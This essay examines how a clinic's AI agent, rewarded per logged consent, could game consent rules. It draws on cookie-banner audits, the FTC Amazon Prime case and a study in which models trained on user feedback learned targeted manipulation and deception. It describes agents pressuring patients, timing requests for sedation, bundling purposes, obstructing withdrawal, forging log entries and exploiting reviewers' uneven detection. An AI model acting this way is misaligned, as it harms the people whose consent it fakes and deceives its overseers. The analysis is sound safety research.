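So far, the software agent at Ana's clinic has only waited for a scanned form and sent the record. Whenever her consent was invalid, people were responsible: a receptionist misinformed her, a manager threatened her, or someone forgot to log a withdrawal. In a well-run clinic, such failures may be rare enough that a signature is still good evidence of valid consent. It stops being good evidence if the agent also asks for the consent, can choose how to ask, and earns a reward for each record it sends.

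The problem comes from combining the clinic's rule with the agent's reward. An agent could follow the rule by never sharing anything, but the reward gives it a reason to share, and the rule then prevents it from sharing only until a *consent* is logged. If the agent gets a *consent* logged without getting real permission, that is specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a stated objective while defeating its purpose.

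### A hundred patients

Suppose the agent needs permission to send the records of 100 patients to the research company. It can ask them plainly, pressure them, or write *consent* in the log without asking. It then sends the records of every patient whose consent is logged. The table uses invented numbers to compare two ways of scoring the result.

| Method | Logged consents | Valid consents | +1 for each share with a logged consent | +1 for each valid share, −1 for each invalid one |
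|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 40 | 36 | 40 | 36 − 4 = 32 |
| Pressured request | 90 | 36 | 90 | 36 − 54 = −18 |
| Forged log entry | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 − 100 = −100 |

The two scores rank the methods in opposite orders. The formal rule can't be used to choose between the rankings, because it holds in every trace whichever method the agent uses. Each transfer follows a logged consent, and nobody has logged a withdrawal.

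The same 36 patients give valid consent to both the plain request and the pressured one, because they would have agreed without pressure. Four other patients sign the plain request but misunderstand it. Pressure adds 50 more signatures, none of which is valid consent.

A signature is evidence of valid consent only if it is more likely to appear when the consent is valid than when it isn't. Of the 100 patients, 36 are willing and 64 are unwilling. All the willing patients sign the plain request, but only 4 of the unwilling ones do (6.25 percent), so a willing patient is 16 times as likely to sign as an unwilling one. Under pressure, all the willing patients still sign, but so do 54 of the unwilling ones (about 84 percent), and the ratio falls to about 1.2. If the agent forges the entries, every patient has one, so the ratio is exactly 1 and an entry is no evidence of what the patient wants.

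An auditor could easily miss the change. Suppose she checks the plain request, finds that 90 percent of its signatures are valid, and keeps using that figure after the agent starts to apply pressure. She will estimate that 81 of the 90 new signatures are valid, but only 36 are.

The agent can raise its score honestly up to a point. If ten of the unwilling patients refuse only because the form is confusing, a clearer form could produce ten more valid consents, so the agent would have a reason to write one. But once everyone who would freely agree has done so, further logged consents can only come from people whose consent isn't valid.

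An agent can learn to pressure patients without understanding what pressure is. It could try two closing lines at random, "You are free to say no" and "Your doctor has already approved this", and keep whichever gets more signatures. If the line about the doctor gets more, the agent will use it, even if it works by making patients afraid to disagree.

### Vague wording and bad timing

An agent can get more signatures by telling patients less. "Help us improve care for everyone" will probably put off fewer people than "A private company will receive your whole record", even though both sentences may be true.

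Websites in Europe ask visitors to accept cookies, the small files that let advertisers track people online. Pesch, Pandit and colleagues (2022), in *COnSeNT 2022*, point out that a website may be able to make money from consent signals, which gives it an incentive to collect as many as possible. Santos and Rossi (2021), in *Cookie Banners, What's the Purpose?*, annotated the text of around 400 cookie banners on popular English-language sites. They found that 61 percent mentioned vague purposes such as "user experience enhancement", and 30 percent framed the request in positive terms. They judged that 89 percent broke the law in some way. The study didn't measure how many extra clicks the vague wording produced.

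The agent can also choose when to ask for consent. If it has access to the clinic's schedule, it may find that patients sign most readily in the hour after a procedure. It could learn to send its requests then with no concept of sedation, and signing while drowsy, as Ana did, would become routine.

Attention also varies during the day. In Anthropic's study of permission requests, testers became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as they received more requests. The agent in that study wasn't trying to tire them out, but an agent rewarded for approvals could do so deliberately by sending dozens of harmless requests before a dangerous one.

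### Making "no" more expensive than "yes"

*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on how making refusal harder affects consent. Forty people in the United States installed a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to the websites they visited in everyday life. Each person saw eight designs four times each, giving 1,280 answers. When the researchers removed the "reject all" button from the first page, so that refusing took extra clicks, the consent rate rose by 22 to 23 percentage points.

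Because the same people saw both designs, differences in how much they valued privacy can't explain the increase. Roughly one answer in five depended on where the button was. The sample was small and mostly university-educated, and the researchers excluded eight other people who said that taking part had affected their answers. Still, real websites can also make rejecting harder than accepting, and most of the 680 popular UK sites that Nouwens and colleagues examined did. Half had no "reject all" button, only 12.6 percent made rejecting everything as easy as accepting everything, and none put the "accept all" button on a second page.

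Defaults can have an even larger effect. Nouwens and colleagues report a separate experiment by Utz and colleagues in which acceptance rose from 0.16 percent to 83.55 percent when the options were preselected. The lower figure probably misses some people who didn't mind tracking but didn't bother to tick a box. Even so, changing the default made recorded acceptance about 500 times as common, so the signal depends mostly on the designer's choice.

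When a website requires an extra click to refuse, a person who accepts to avoid that click seems to give the site weaker permission than it claims, even if nobody would call the click coercion. The click is a minor penalty, but Dougherty's account of duress sets no minimum severity. The test is whether people can legitimately complain about the penalty. European visitors can, because regulators hold that a site must make refusing as easy as accepting.

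Some sites instead charge visitors who want to avoid tracking cookies. For *When the Abyss Looks Back* (2026), Singh, Jin and Kim crawled 14,000 websites in 2025 and detected cookie banners on 838 sites in their EU sample. Of these, 72 had such a charge. One German site charged €4 and a Spanish one €36.

The clinic's agent could tell Ana that refusing may delay her next appointment while staff process the refusal. If the warning is true only because the agent put refusals in a slower queue, the agent created the penalty it is warning her about.

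### Bundling

A patient who would share her blood results for diabetes research may not want a company to have her psychiatric notes. If the agent makes the two requests separately, it might earn a reward for the first but not the second. If it puts both on one form, patients who care about the research may sign for both.

Nouwens and colleagues also found that consent fell by 8 to 20 percentage points when the first page of a pop-up had separate controls for purposes or companies, compared with a simple choice between accepting and rejecting everything. People used the controls to agree to some purposes or companies and not others in only 17 of the 1,280 answers (1.3 percent).

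Participants rarely looked past the first page, and 93 percent of their interactions ended there, so their behavior is weak evidence that hardly anyone wants to choose between purposes. Reading further would have been a lot of work on a real site. UK sites that listed the companies receiving data named a median of 315. Where sites described those companies, the descriptions averaged nearly 8,000 words, which takes about half an hour to read.

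The bundled click still satisfies a rule that checks each transfer's purpose against the logged consents. If the form lists research, marketing and insurance, the agent can log three consents when Ana clicks once. A monitor will then find a matching entry for each transfer, but nothing in the log to show that she wanted only research.

### Making withdrawal difficult

An agent that earns a reward for every share also has a reason to keep old consents in force. Suppose the clinic sends the company an update of each record every month for a year. If a patient withdraws after the first update, the agent loses 11 rewards, so preventing that withdrawal earns it as much as collecting 11 new signatures that each allow a single transfer. The "since" rule gives the agent no reason to help the patient withdraw, because it requires the agent to stop sharing only after someone has logged the withdrawal.

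*Measuring Compliance of Consent Revocation on the Web* (Kancherla, Bielova and colleagues, 2024) examined the top 200 websites and found that about 20 percent made it difficult to revoke consent. Singh and colleagues report much higher figures. Of the 838 EU sites with banners, their tool found no way to withdraw consent on 358 (about 43 percent) and classified withdrawal as hard on another 275.

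The higher figures partly reflect a strict definition. The tool counts withdrawal as hard if, for example, the first page of the banner doesn't mention that visitors can change their minds. It also searches for particular words and icons, so it can miss an unusual withdrawal button. Some of the study's other results look doubtful because its main table reports no highlighted "accept" buttons in any region, while its text links two banner suppliers to that design. The safest conclusion from the two audits is that a substantial minority of sites make it harder to withdraw consent than to give it.

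### Writing the entry

An agent can obtain a consent token most easily without involving the person. Basin and colleagues noticed that even an enforcer, which has no reward to maximize, could do this.

Their rule requires an unrevoked consent for any use of personal data. When a system tries to use Ana's data without one, an enforcer could therefore satisfy the rule in several ways:

- Block the use.
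- Remove the event that identifies the data as personal.
- Log a consent for her.
- If she consented earlier and then withdrew, suppress the withdrawal.

Only blocking the use of her data protects her. Basin and colleagues consider logging a consent whenever processing happens, but reject this because it would defeat the principle of free consent. They instead specify what the enforcer may do with each type of event. It may suppress a use of data, but it may only observe consents, revocations and events that identify data as personal, which rules out all three tricks.

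Banning the enforcer from causing any events would be simpler, but it would stop the enforcer from doing useful work. Another of Basin and colleagues' rules requires a system to delete a person's data within 30 days of a request. If the deadline is near and the data hasn't been deleted, the enforcer has to cause the deletion. So they allow it to cause deletions but not deletion *requests*, which have to come from the person.

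The same restriction would stop the clinic's agent from forging entries if it applied to every program that can write to the log. Limiting only the enforcer to observing consent would help little, because the agent it supervises could still add a row to the database. With forging ruled out, the pressured request has the highest remaining score in the table, at 90.

Forged consent also occurs on real websites. *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (2019) describes an audit of the consent that websites store in a visitor's browser. Of 1,426 sites, 141 (10 percent) stored a positive consent before the visitor had made any choice. Of a subset of 560, 27 (5 percent) stored consent to everything after the visitor had opted out. The audit can't establish whether this was deliberate or a programming mistake, but the companies that read the stored consent receive the same signal either way.

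A less obvious method is to count ordinary behaviour as consent. Nouwens and colleagues found that about a third of the 680 UK sites they studied did this. Visiting the page was enough on 16.8 percent of all the sites, and others counted scrolling or closing the pop-up. A program that logs *consent* whenever somebody opens a page is hardly different from one that forges the entry, although its entry is based on something the visitor did.

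Singh and colleagues found that 44 percent of the EU sites with banners set cookies before the visitor chose anything, and 23 percent still had cookies after a refusal. These figures are weaker evidence of forged consent than the stored signals, because a site can set a cookie without recording consent, and the law lets sites set some cookies without asking, such as those that keep a visitor logged in.

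### Amazon Prime

The cookie studies compare finished designs. A lawsuit over Amazon Prime, a subscription service for fast delivery and video, gives more detail about how an organisation arrives at such designs. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Amazon in 2023, alleging that it had knowingly enrolled millions of people in Prime without their consent. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) quotes many internal documents, although the public version blacks out most of the figures.

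According to the complaint, Amazon judged the department that ran Prime by its number of subscribers. Before checkout, shoppers reached a page with a large orange button that read "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping" and a much less noticeable link to decline. Pressing the button started a Prime trial, which turned into a paid subscription unless the customer cancelled it. In 2018 an internal project concluded that the button didn't make it clear customers were signing up for Prime, that some customers missed the link to decline, and that the price and automatic renewal were not prominent.

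The project team tested clearer versions on a small share of customers. They changed the button to "Start your 30-day FREE trial", changed the link to "No Thanks" and moved the price out of the small print. Subscriptions fell, and the Prime department ended the project. The FTC alleges that Amazon tried clearer designs four times between 2018 and 2021, and that its leaders reversed them each time because subscriptions dropped.

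At a meeting in September 2018, managers discussed how many sign-ups Amazon was willing to lose to prevent unintended ones. This closely resembles the table of 100 patients. The Prime department opposed changes that would reduce subscriptions. A separate design department, which Amazon judged partly by how many customer frustrations it eliminated, supported them. Both departments had the same research. According to a later memo, clearer designs would "right size" the membership to people who had joined intentionally, which made those designs "a bad guy to total Prime member balance".

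Other practices in the complaint fit other ways that consent can be invalid. Customers who tried to subscribe only to Prime Video, which cost less, could end up with the full Prime service, which is bundling. Joining took one or two clicks, but cancelling on a computer took at least six, across four pages with 15 options. Amazon internally called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long epic about the Trojan War, and measured its success by how many cancellations it prevented.

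Daniel Castro, vice president of the technology policy think tank ITIF, called the complaint "weak tea" and said that its main evidence was the difference between two clicks and six (ITIF, 2023). He has a point about the clicks, since a company may reasonably ask departing customers whether they would like a discount. But the reversed tests are better evidence than the click count. If subscriptions fall when a button describes what it does, some of the earlier subscribers probably hadn't known what they were agreeing to. The size of the fall would help show how many, but the public complaint doesn't include it.

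In September 2025, before the trial, Judge John Chun ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting customers' billing information before it disclosed Prime's main terms, according to the legal news service MLex. He left the cancellation process for the trial because there was "competing evidence" about whether it was simple, according to Subscription Insider's *Amazon Prime Faces Trial After Judge Rules Subscription Practices Violated Federal Law*.

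Amazon settled later that month, just after the trial began. The FTC announced a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million people affected by unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation. Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) reports that neither the company nor its executives admitted guilt, and quotes Amazon as saying it works hard to make joining and cancelling "clear and simple". The claims about internal motives therefore remain allegations, apart from what the court decided.

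The FTC alleges that employees objected for years, and that executives accepted clearer designs as long as subscriptions didn't fall. A company that follows this policy will choose the buttons that perform best, even if they confuse customers, without anyone needing to set out to deceive them.

### Models trained on approval

Training a language model on users' approval creates a similar selection process, but much faster than a series of meetings does. For example, a company might reward a chatbot whenever a user gives its reply a thumbs up. In an early test of the risks, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning with simulated users. The models reliably learned extreme ways to win positive feedback, including manipulation and deception.

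Even when only 2 percent of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with the other users.

For the clinic, that would mean two patients out of 100. The agent would gain little by pressuring them, but it would lose nothing, and reinforcement learning can find small gains. A reviewer who interviewed ten of the 100 patients at random would have an 81 percent chance of meeting neither (90/100 × 89/99). She would probably report that the agent asks politely and explains everything.

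Applying this experiment to consent requires an inference. A thumbs up rates a reply the user has already received, whereas consent permits something that hasn't happened yet, and people may be more careful when they give permission. The users were also simulated, so the researchers decided how vulnerable they were. The models are now two years old, and current ones are far more capable. This could make an agent better at finding susceptible patients, but also better at recognising that it shouldn't exploit them. The experiment shows that rewarding approval can teach a model targeted manipulation, but it doesn't measure how often today's agents would do this.

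A similar experiment could test consent directly. Researchers would decide what each simulated patient understands, wants and fears, reward an agent for each logged agreement, and then count how many of the agreements were valid. They would run the same agent without the reward as a baseline.

### Can better training prevent this?

A developer could object that nobody competent would reward a clinic's agent only for logged consents. Developers can also penalise bad behaviour, and small penalties would be enough in the example.

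Suppose the agent still earns 1 for each share, but pays a fine *f* whenever reviewers discover that a consent was invalid, which they do with probability *p*. Its expected scores are then:

- Plain request: 40 − 4*pf*
- Pressured request: 90 − 54*pf*
- Forged entries: 100 − 100*pf*

The plain request scores higher than forgery when *pf* is above 0.625 and higher than pressure when *pf* is above 1. With a fine of 10, reviewers need to catch only slightly more than one invalid consent in ten for the plain request to score higher than both. The last column of the table corresponds to a fine of 2 and reviewers who catch every invalid consent. If *pf* rises above 10, even the plain request has a negative score, and the agent scores higher by asking no one.

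This is a good argument against fatalism, but it assumes that reviewers are equally likely to discover every kind of invalid consent. Suppose they catch half of all misunderstandings, because patients willingly explain what they thought the form meant, but only one in 50 cases of intimidation, because frightened patients keep quiet. With a fine of 10 per discovered case, the plain request is worth 40 − 20 = 20. An agent that intimidates the 50 extra patients gets 90 − 20 − 10 = 60, while one that misleads them gets 90 − 20 − 250 = −180. Training with this fine therefore favors intimidating patients over misleading them.

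Developers may do better to train an agent to be generally unwilling to manipulate people, which would also protect patients in cases that reviewers can't check. Developers already try to train models to be honest, and a model that aims for what Ana wants has no reason to seek a signature she doesn't mean. But it is hard to tell such an agent from one that behaves well only where bad behaviour isn't rewarded. Williams and Carroll's models treated most users appropriately, so anyone who tested them on typical users would have approved of them. Williams and Carroll also tried continued safety training, and using another language model to filter out problematic outputs during training. These methods helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes leading to subtler manipulation.

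A filter of this kind might catch an agent that lies in writing, but it is less likely to catch one that sends a fair message to a sedated patient, because nothing in the text is wrong.

### Can blocking rules prevent it?

Rules that block particular acts apply whatever the agent's objective is. If the agent can't write consent entries, it can't forge them, however large the reward. Developers could also set the wording of the form in advance, require a "no" button the same size as the "yes" button, and let patients withdraw with one click, so that the agent doesn't control the request and can't optimize it.

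The FTC's settlement with Amazon requires a clear button for declining Prime and prohibits one that reads "No, I don't want Free Shipping". During enrolment, Amazon must disclose the cost, the renewal terms and how to cancel. It must also let customers cancel by the same method they used to sign up.

There is evidence that such requirements can change behaviour on a large scale. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) used archived web pages to follow 11,364 websites in 30 European countries. The compliance rate, measured by whether banners offered a "reject all" button, rose from 2.94 percent in 2018 to 30.66 percent in 2024. Countries whose regulators issued clearer guidance and took stronger action had higher rates. In December 2021, for example, the French regulator penalised Google and Meta for not putting a "reject" button alongside "accept",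 and Google then changed its banner across the EU.

The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, and the method captured only about half of the banners that the researchers found by hand. But the trend is large, and it goes against the websites' financial interest, since a visible "reject" button reduces consent. The change took six years, and most sites still failed the test at the end. The companies that supply ready-made banners hardly responded to regulators, and Dimova and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from website owners.

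Rules like these work best where a violation leaves something to inspect, such as a missing button, a long cancellation process or a consent entry with no matching click. They are harder to write for an agent that talks to patients in its own words, since nobody can list in advance every sentence that might frighten someone. Following them also guarantees only what they cover. A website can add a "reject all" button, pass Dimova and colleagues' test and still record a refusal as consent to everything, as 27 sites did in the 2019 audit.

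## Specifying consent by more than its record

The clinic could record more than a bare *consent* entry. *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) describes building a detailed consent log at a consumer technology company. The log linked each user's acceptance to the exact version of the terms of service and to that user's previous acceptance. In a dispute, the company could show who had agreed to what and when, but the median user had spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen.

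### A record for every action

Kadaboina calls a log like this proof of acceptance. It shows that someone agreed to a document at a certain time, but not that they understood it or kept to it. For AI agents, Kadaboina proposes proof of adherence: before each action, the agent records which clause it checked, what it decided and why. The protocol applies when one agent uses another agent's services, and it has three types of record:

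- A PolicyDocument contains the service's terms, split into clauses that each permit, prohibit or require something. A digital fingerprint identifies the exact version.
- A ConsentRecord is the calling agent's answer to one version. For every clause, the agent enters whether it understood the clause and whether it disputes it. The overall decision is accepted, rejected or conditional.
- An AdherenceEvent covers one attempted action. It gives the clause, the decision (permit, deny or escalate) and the agent's reasoning in ordinary language.

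Suppose the research company's agent requests data from the clinic's agent, whose terms prohibit combining the records of different patients. The company's agent can dispute that clause and accept the other terms. The clinic's agent then blocks only the services that the disputed clause governs.

This agreement differs from Ana's because the company's agent is accepting limits on what it may do, not permitting anyone to use something of its own. Under American law, its acceptance can bind the firm it works for. Ana's wishes affect this agreement only if the clinic has written them into the terms. If the clinic misread her form, both agents can wrong her even if they follow the protocol perfectly.

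Kadaboina tested nine properties with a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach:

- The calling agent never uses a service unless its records include an accepted or conditional decision.
- The two lists of records only ever grow.
- Every AdherenceEvent refers to a valid ConsentRecord.
- Before any use of a service, there is a "permit" for an undisputed clause.
- A disputed clause always leads to "deny" or "escalate".
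- A disputed clause never leads to "permit".
- After a change to its model, tools or settings, the agent can't use a service until it consents again.
- New terms eventually lead to a new ConsentRecord.
- A changed agent eventually consents again.

All nine held in every state the checker reached when it was limited to three versions of the terms, two versions of the agent's configuration and four AdherenceEvents. Kadaboina acknowledges that this doesn't prove they hold for longer runs.

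The requirement to consent again after a change is the most original part. An agent that accepted the terms on Monday may run on a different model by Tuesday, and may then interpret a clause differently. The clinic doesn't check for a comparable change in Ana, and treats her signature the same way whether she was alert or sedated when she signed.

The first property is weaker than it looks because it is a "once" rule, which any past acceptance satisfies. If the agent accepts version 1 of the terms and then rejects version 2, its records still include an acceptance. The protocol has a separate state for rejected terms, which should block the agent, but the first property would hold even if the agent weren't blocked.

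### "Understood: true"

The calling agent fills in the "understood" field itself. In Kadaboina's demonstration, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reads three prohibitions on behalf of a marketing agent and marks all three as understood. The marketing agent then blocks one of its own requests, whose stated purpose is behavioural profiling, and proceeds with another for statistical analysis.

Kadaboina's comparison of the two kinds of proof lists understanding as "verified" under proof of adherence. That label is too strong, as Kadaboina concedes in discussing the paper's limitations, because an agent could mark a prohibition as understood and then break it. An agent can enter "true" whether or not it understood the clause, so the field is another consent token. The written reasoning and the stated purpose have the same weakness. For example, an agent that profiles customers can call its work statistics.

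Kadaboina replies that a false entry makes bad faith easier to prove than it would be with no entry. This is an advantage in court, but it comes after the harm. The records are also quick to check, with a chain of 20 ConsentRecords taking less than half a millisecond on a laptop.

### Quizzes and second clicks

A quiz is better evidence of understanding than a box marked "understood", because people who don't understand the form are more likely to fail the quiz. How much the quiz helps depends on what was wrong with the consent.

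Take the previous section's 100 invented patients. Four of the 40 who signed the plain request had misunderstood it, and pressure added 50 more signatures. Suppose those 50 patients understand the form, that patients who understand it pass the quiz 90 percent of the time, and that the others pass 30 percent of the time. On average:

| | Plain request | Pressured request |
|---|---|---|
| Willing patients who pass | 32.4 | 32.4 |
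| Confused patients who pass | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Pressured patients who pass | 0 | 45 |
| Valid share before the quiz | 90% | 40% |
| Valid share after the quiz | 96% | 41% |

The quiz removes most of the misunderstandings but hardly affects consent given under pressure, because frightened patients can answer questions about the form as well as anyone. It also turns away a tenth of the willing patients. Retakes would let them pass, but with unlimited attempts the confused patients would eventually pass too, and the valid share would return to 90 percent. An agent rewarded for each pass could produce the same result sooner by printing the answers just above the questions.

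Confirmation steps, such as "Are you sure?", can provide less evidence of valid consent than they seem to. With the plain request, a willing patient is 16 times as likely to sign as an unwilling one. If a second request were independent evidence of the same strength, a willing patient would be 16 × 16 = 256 times as likely as an unwilling one to sign both, and about 99 percent of the double signatures would be valid. But someone who misread the form will probably still misunderstand it two seconds later, so an immediate second click adds very little evidence.

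A confirmation is better evidence of valid consent when the circumstances have changed. If the clinic asks Ana again on Tuesday, the sedative will have worn off. If someone independent phones her at home, her manager won't be in the room. But extra confirmations add to approval fatigue.

### Agreement with exceptions

Lawyers also specify agreement by starting from the outward act and listing what can undo it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called such concepts defeasible in a 1949 paper. His main example was the contract, which can fail even after an offer and an acceptance because of misrepresentation, duress, insanity or drunkenness. Some theorists wanted to replace this list of defences with a single requirement of "true, full and free consent". Hart thought this misleading unless the phrase was just a summary of the defences. He later gave up the paper's wider theory of human action,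 but the idea of defeasibility survived.

For the clinic, a defeasible rule might read:

agreed ∧ not shown(misled) ∧ not shown(coerced) ∧ not shown(incompetent) → may share

The clinic would still need its existing rules on scope and withdrawal. "Not shown" means that nobody has established the exception so far, though it may still hold. In ordinary logic, a new fact never removes an earlier conclusion, but here it can. On Wednesday nobody has shown an exception, so the agent may share Ana's record. If a nurse establishes on Thursday that Ana was sedated when she signed, the clinic has to conclude that her signature never gave it permission.

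A withdrawal on Thursday would be different, because it wouldn't affect Wednesday's transfer. Renzo argues that people can't revoke consent to something that has already happened, because if they could, nobody could reliably act within other people's consent. Proof of sedation, by contrast, shows that there was no valid consent in the first place. For each exception, the log therefore needs the date it applied and the date someone established it.

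The defeasible rule does no better than the old one when the agent acts. On Wednesday nobody has yet shown that Ana was misled, sedated or threatened, so the agent sends her record in all three histories. The defeasible rule is an improvement afterwards, when the clinic has a reason to reopen the case.

### Who has to prove it?

Under the rule above, Ana has to show that something went wrong. The clinic could reverse the burden of proof:

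agreed ∧ shown(informed) ∧ shown(competent) ∧ shown(uncoerced) → may share

The two rules give different results when nobody can show either thing, which will be most of the time if the only evidence is a scanned form.

Article 7 of the GDPR requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate consent. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered an online lottery run by the company Planet49, which showed entrants a pre-ticked box agreeing to cookies. The court held that leaving the box ticked wasn't valid consent. Somebody who doesn't untick a box may not have read the text beside it, or even noticed the box.

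A year later, the court considered paper contracts from Orange România, a mobile phone company. According to the CJEU (2020), the contracts stated that customers had agreed to let the company keep copies of their identity documents. The company had ticked the box beside that clause before customers signed.

A summary by the law firm Wiggin lists three situations in which such a signed contract doesn't demonstrate valid consent. In the first, the company ticked the box itself. In the second, the contract misled customers about whether they could refuse and still get a phone contract. In the third, the company unduly affected customers' freedom to object by requiring them to fill in an extra form to refuse. All three tests concern what the company did, so the court could set them without finding out what any particular customer had understood or wanted.

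Taken literally, the reversed rule would stop the clinic from sharing anything, since nobody can prove that no one has threatened Ana. Splitting the burden of proof would be fairer. The clinic should have to prove facts about what it controls, such as what the form said, when staff presented it and what happened to patients who refused. If Ana raised a concern about a threat that the clinic had no sign of, she would not have to prove it, and the clinic would have to stop sharing and investigate. This would still not protect a patient who is too frightened to speak.

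The burden of proof also gives organisations a reason to collect proof. If the clinic has to demonstrate understanding, the easiest response is to add a tick box that says "I have understood the above".

### When is a signature good enough?

Certainty is out of reach, so the clinic could treat a signature as evidence and act when the evidence is strong enough. Let *p* be the probability that a signature reflects valid consent. Sharing a record with valid consent brings a benefit *b*, sharing without it does a harm *c*, and not sharing counts as zero. The expected value of sharing is

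*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*,

which is positive when *p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*). With the invented figures, *p* is 36/40 = 0.9 for the plain request and 36/90 = 0.4 for the pressured one.

| Harm compared with benefit | Threshold | Plain request (0.9) | Pressured request (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 0.33 | Share | Share |
| Equal | 0.50 | Share | Don't share |
| Four times as large | 0.80 | Share | Don't share |
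| Nineteen times as large | 0.95 | Don't share | Don't share |

Suppose a wrongful transfer is four times as bad as a rightful one is good, and the clinic keeps using the 0.9 figure after the agent starts to pressure patients. For the 90 pressured signatures, the clinic expects 81 rightful transfers and 9 wrongful ones, a net benefit of 81 − 4 × 9 = 45. In fact, 36 are rightful and 54 are wrongful, so the net benefit is 36 − 4 × 54 = −180.

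The forms look the same as before. But the 0.9 depended on both how the clinic asked and whom it asked. If only ten patients in 100 were willing, the same plain request would produce ten valid signatures and about 5.6 invalid ones. Then *p* would be about 0.64, and the clinic shouldn't share at all.

The clinic therefore needs a separate check for each way of asking and each group of patients. Small samples can catch a big change. Suppose an auditor interviews ten patients who signed, can tell which consents are valid, and requires at least eight to be valid. She would fail the plain request about 4 percent of the time and pass the pressured one less than 1 percent of the time. This kind of check doesn't work for an agent that words every request differently, because there is no single way of asking to sample from.

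The threshold also has a moral problem. Suppose a survey shows that 95 percent of the clinic's patients would be happy to share their records. That is higher than the 90 percent for a signature, so by this reasoning the clinic could stop asking for consent.

Renzo discusses a similar case from Mollie Gerver. Katya's neighbour is abroad and can't be reached, and a hurricane is about to destroy his porch. Katya can safely infer that he would want her to enter his property and prop up the porch. Renzo thinks she should do so, but that she wouldn't be acting on consent, because she would infer the same thing even if he had decided on a whim to keep her out. Acting on consent means responding to signs of what this person has actually decided. Renzo holds that this matters even if educated guesses would be right more often in the long run.

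The clinic can approximate this by measuring how often an *unwilling* patient ends up with a token. The rate is about 6 percent for the plain request, 84 percent for the pressured one, and 100 percent for the survey, since the survey clears everybody whatever they want. A rule could limit this rate as well as set a threshold for *p*.

### What the asker owes

Many of these difficulties come from trying to establish facts about Ana. In 2010, Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer focused instead on the person asking for consent. They viewed consent as a transaction whose validity depends partly on whether that person has treated the other fairly.

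According to O'Neil, a researcher has a duty to try to inform participants by giving them a fair opportunity to understand, but no duty to succeed. A participant's consent is invalid if he misses something important because the researcher failed in this duty, but it can stand if she explained everything properly and he still misunderstood. O'Neil finds this plausible because no explanation is guaranteed to work, so at some point the mistake has to be the participant's responsibility.

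Trying to inform patients takes more than saying true things. Researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital injected patients with live cancer cells without telling them. O'Neil notes that describing the cells to them, accurately, as "live neoplastic cells" would not have been enough.

The duty also covers what the researcher ought to know. In O'Neil's example, a researcher sincerely tells a cancer patient that a trial drug has a small chance of stopping his disease, but the dose is too low to help anyone, and she should have known that. Under Millum and Bromwich's account, his consent would still be valid, even though her ignorance was negligent. Miller and Wertheimer's account implies that it is invalid, which seems right, because he agreed on the basis of a false claim that it was her job to get right.

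This approach suits a specification because the asker's conduct is much easier to record than Ana's state of mind. In all five of her bad histories, somebody at the clinic did something wrong, even if they only asked her to sign while she was drowsy or overlooked her correction.

But the software agent wasn't responsible for any of these failures. If the specification treats the agent as the one asking for consent, the agent has met its duties in every history. The duties have to fall on the clinic as a whole, or the clinic could divide the work so that no single part ever fails in its duties.

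Critics can object that the view turns an excuse into a permission. If the medic who couldn't explain the 50 percent risk of paralysis to a trapped refugee had done everything she could to explain it, she would be blameless, but it wouldn't follow that the refugee had permitted the move. If we look only at her conduct, we can't tell whether she had permission or only an excuse.

According to O'Neil's survey, even accounts that focus on the asker's duties require the person consenting to have a minimal understanding of the act. On Walker's definition, they must understand every feature of the act that would infringe their rights if they hadn't consented, including any risk serious enough to count. A 50 percent risk of paralysis surely counts, so the refugee's thumbs-up isn't valid consent. The person must also be competent, whatever the asker did. With those two conditions added, a view that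 focuses on the asker's duties excuses much less. It still allows more than some people will accept, since Miller and Wertheimer think consent given under a third party's threat can be valid.

### Permission that leaves something owing

Renzo argues that consent can be defective because of the person receiving it, even when the person giving it is perfectly willing. In his example, a father watches on a security camera as his estranged son prepares to take money from his car. The father can't reach his son but doesn't want him to become a thief, so he silently decides to let him have the money. Renzo holds that the father has consented and no longer has a claim to the money. He calls the consent defective because it didn't guide the behaviour of the son, who was going to take the money anyway. The son may still have strong moral reasons to apologise, explain himself or return the money, although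 his father can't demand this as a right.

The clinic's agent could end up in the son's position. Suppose Ana learns that the agent is about to send her record whether or not she agrees, and she decides she doesn't mind. The agent then has her permission, but only by luck. The clinic should at least explain itself and fix the agent.

Renzo's account doesn't support calling any doubtful consent "defective". A clinic couldn't use the label to justify sending the records of patients who were misled or threatened and apologising later. The father waives his claim freely, and Renzo agrees with the usual view that threats invalidate consent because they give the coercer illegitimate control over the victim's decision.

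Permission and fault can therefore come apart in both directions, and a specification needs to record them separately:

| Case | Did the clinic have permission? | Was the clinic at fault? | What should it do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana is willing, and the agent waits for her answer | Yes | No | Nothing more |
| Ana is willing, but the agent would have sent the record anyway | Yes | Yes | Explain, and fix the agent |
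| A patient has dementia that a careful doctor couldn't have noticed | No | No | Stop, and undo what it can |
| The receptionist lies to Ana | No | Yes | Stop, undo what it can, apologise and compensate her |

### Removing the reason to push

The clinic could also remove the agent's incentive to pressure patients to say yes by giving it one point for each patient it asks, whatever the answer. The plain and pressured requests would then both score 100.

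Even without a direct reward for agreement, the agent would gain nothing from explaining clearly, so it might rush. It could also be rewarded for agreement indirectly. If the clinic trains the same agent to complete research projects that need records, the agent will again do better when patients say yes.

A separate party could ask patients for consent. The agent that sends the records could then only read the answers, much as Basin and colleagues let their enforcer observe consents but not create them. This would stop the sender from forging an entry or timing a request for when a patient is drowsy. But the clinic would still choose who asks. If it renews the contract of whichever firm gets the most signatures, firms that pressure patients will win the work, even if they don't reward their staff for signatures.

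There is little direct evidence on whether either measure works for AI agents. Researchers could test both by simulating patients with known wishes and comparing an agent rewarded for agreement, an agent rewarded for asking, and a separate asker.

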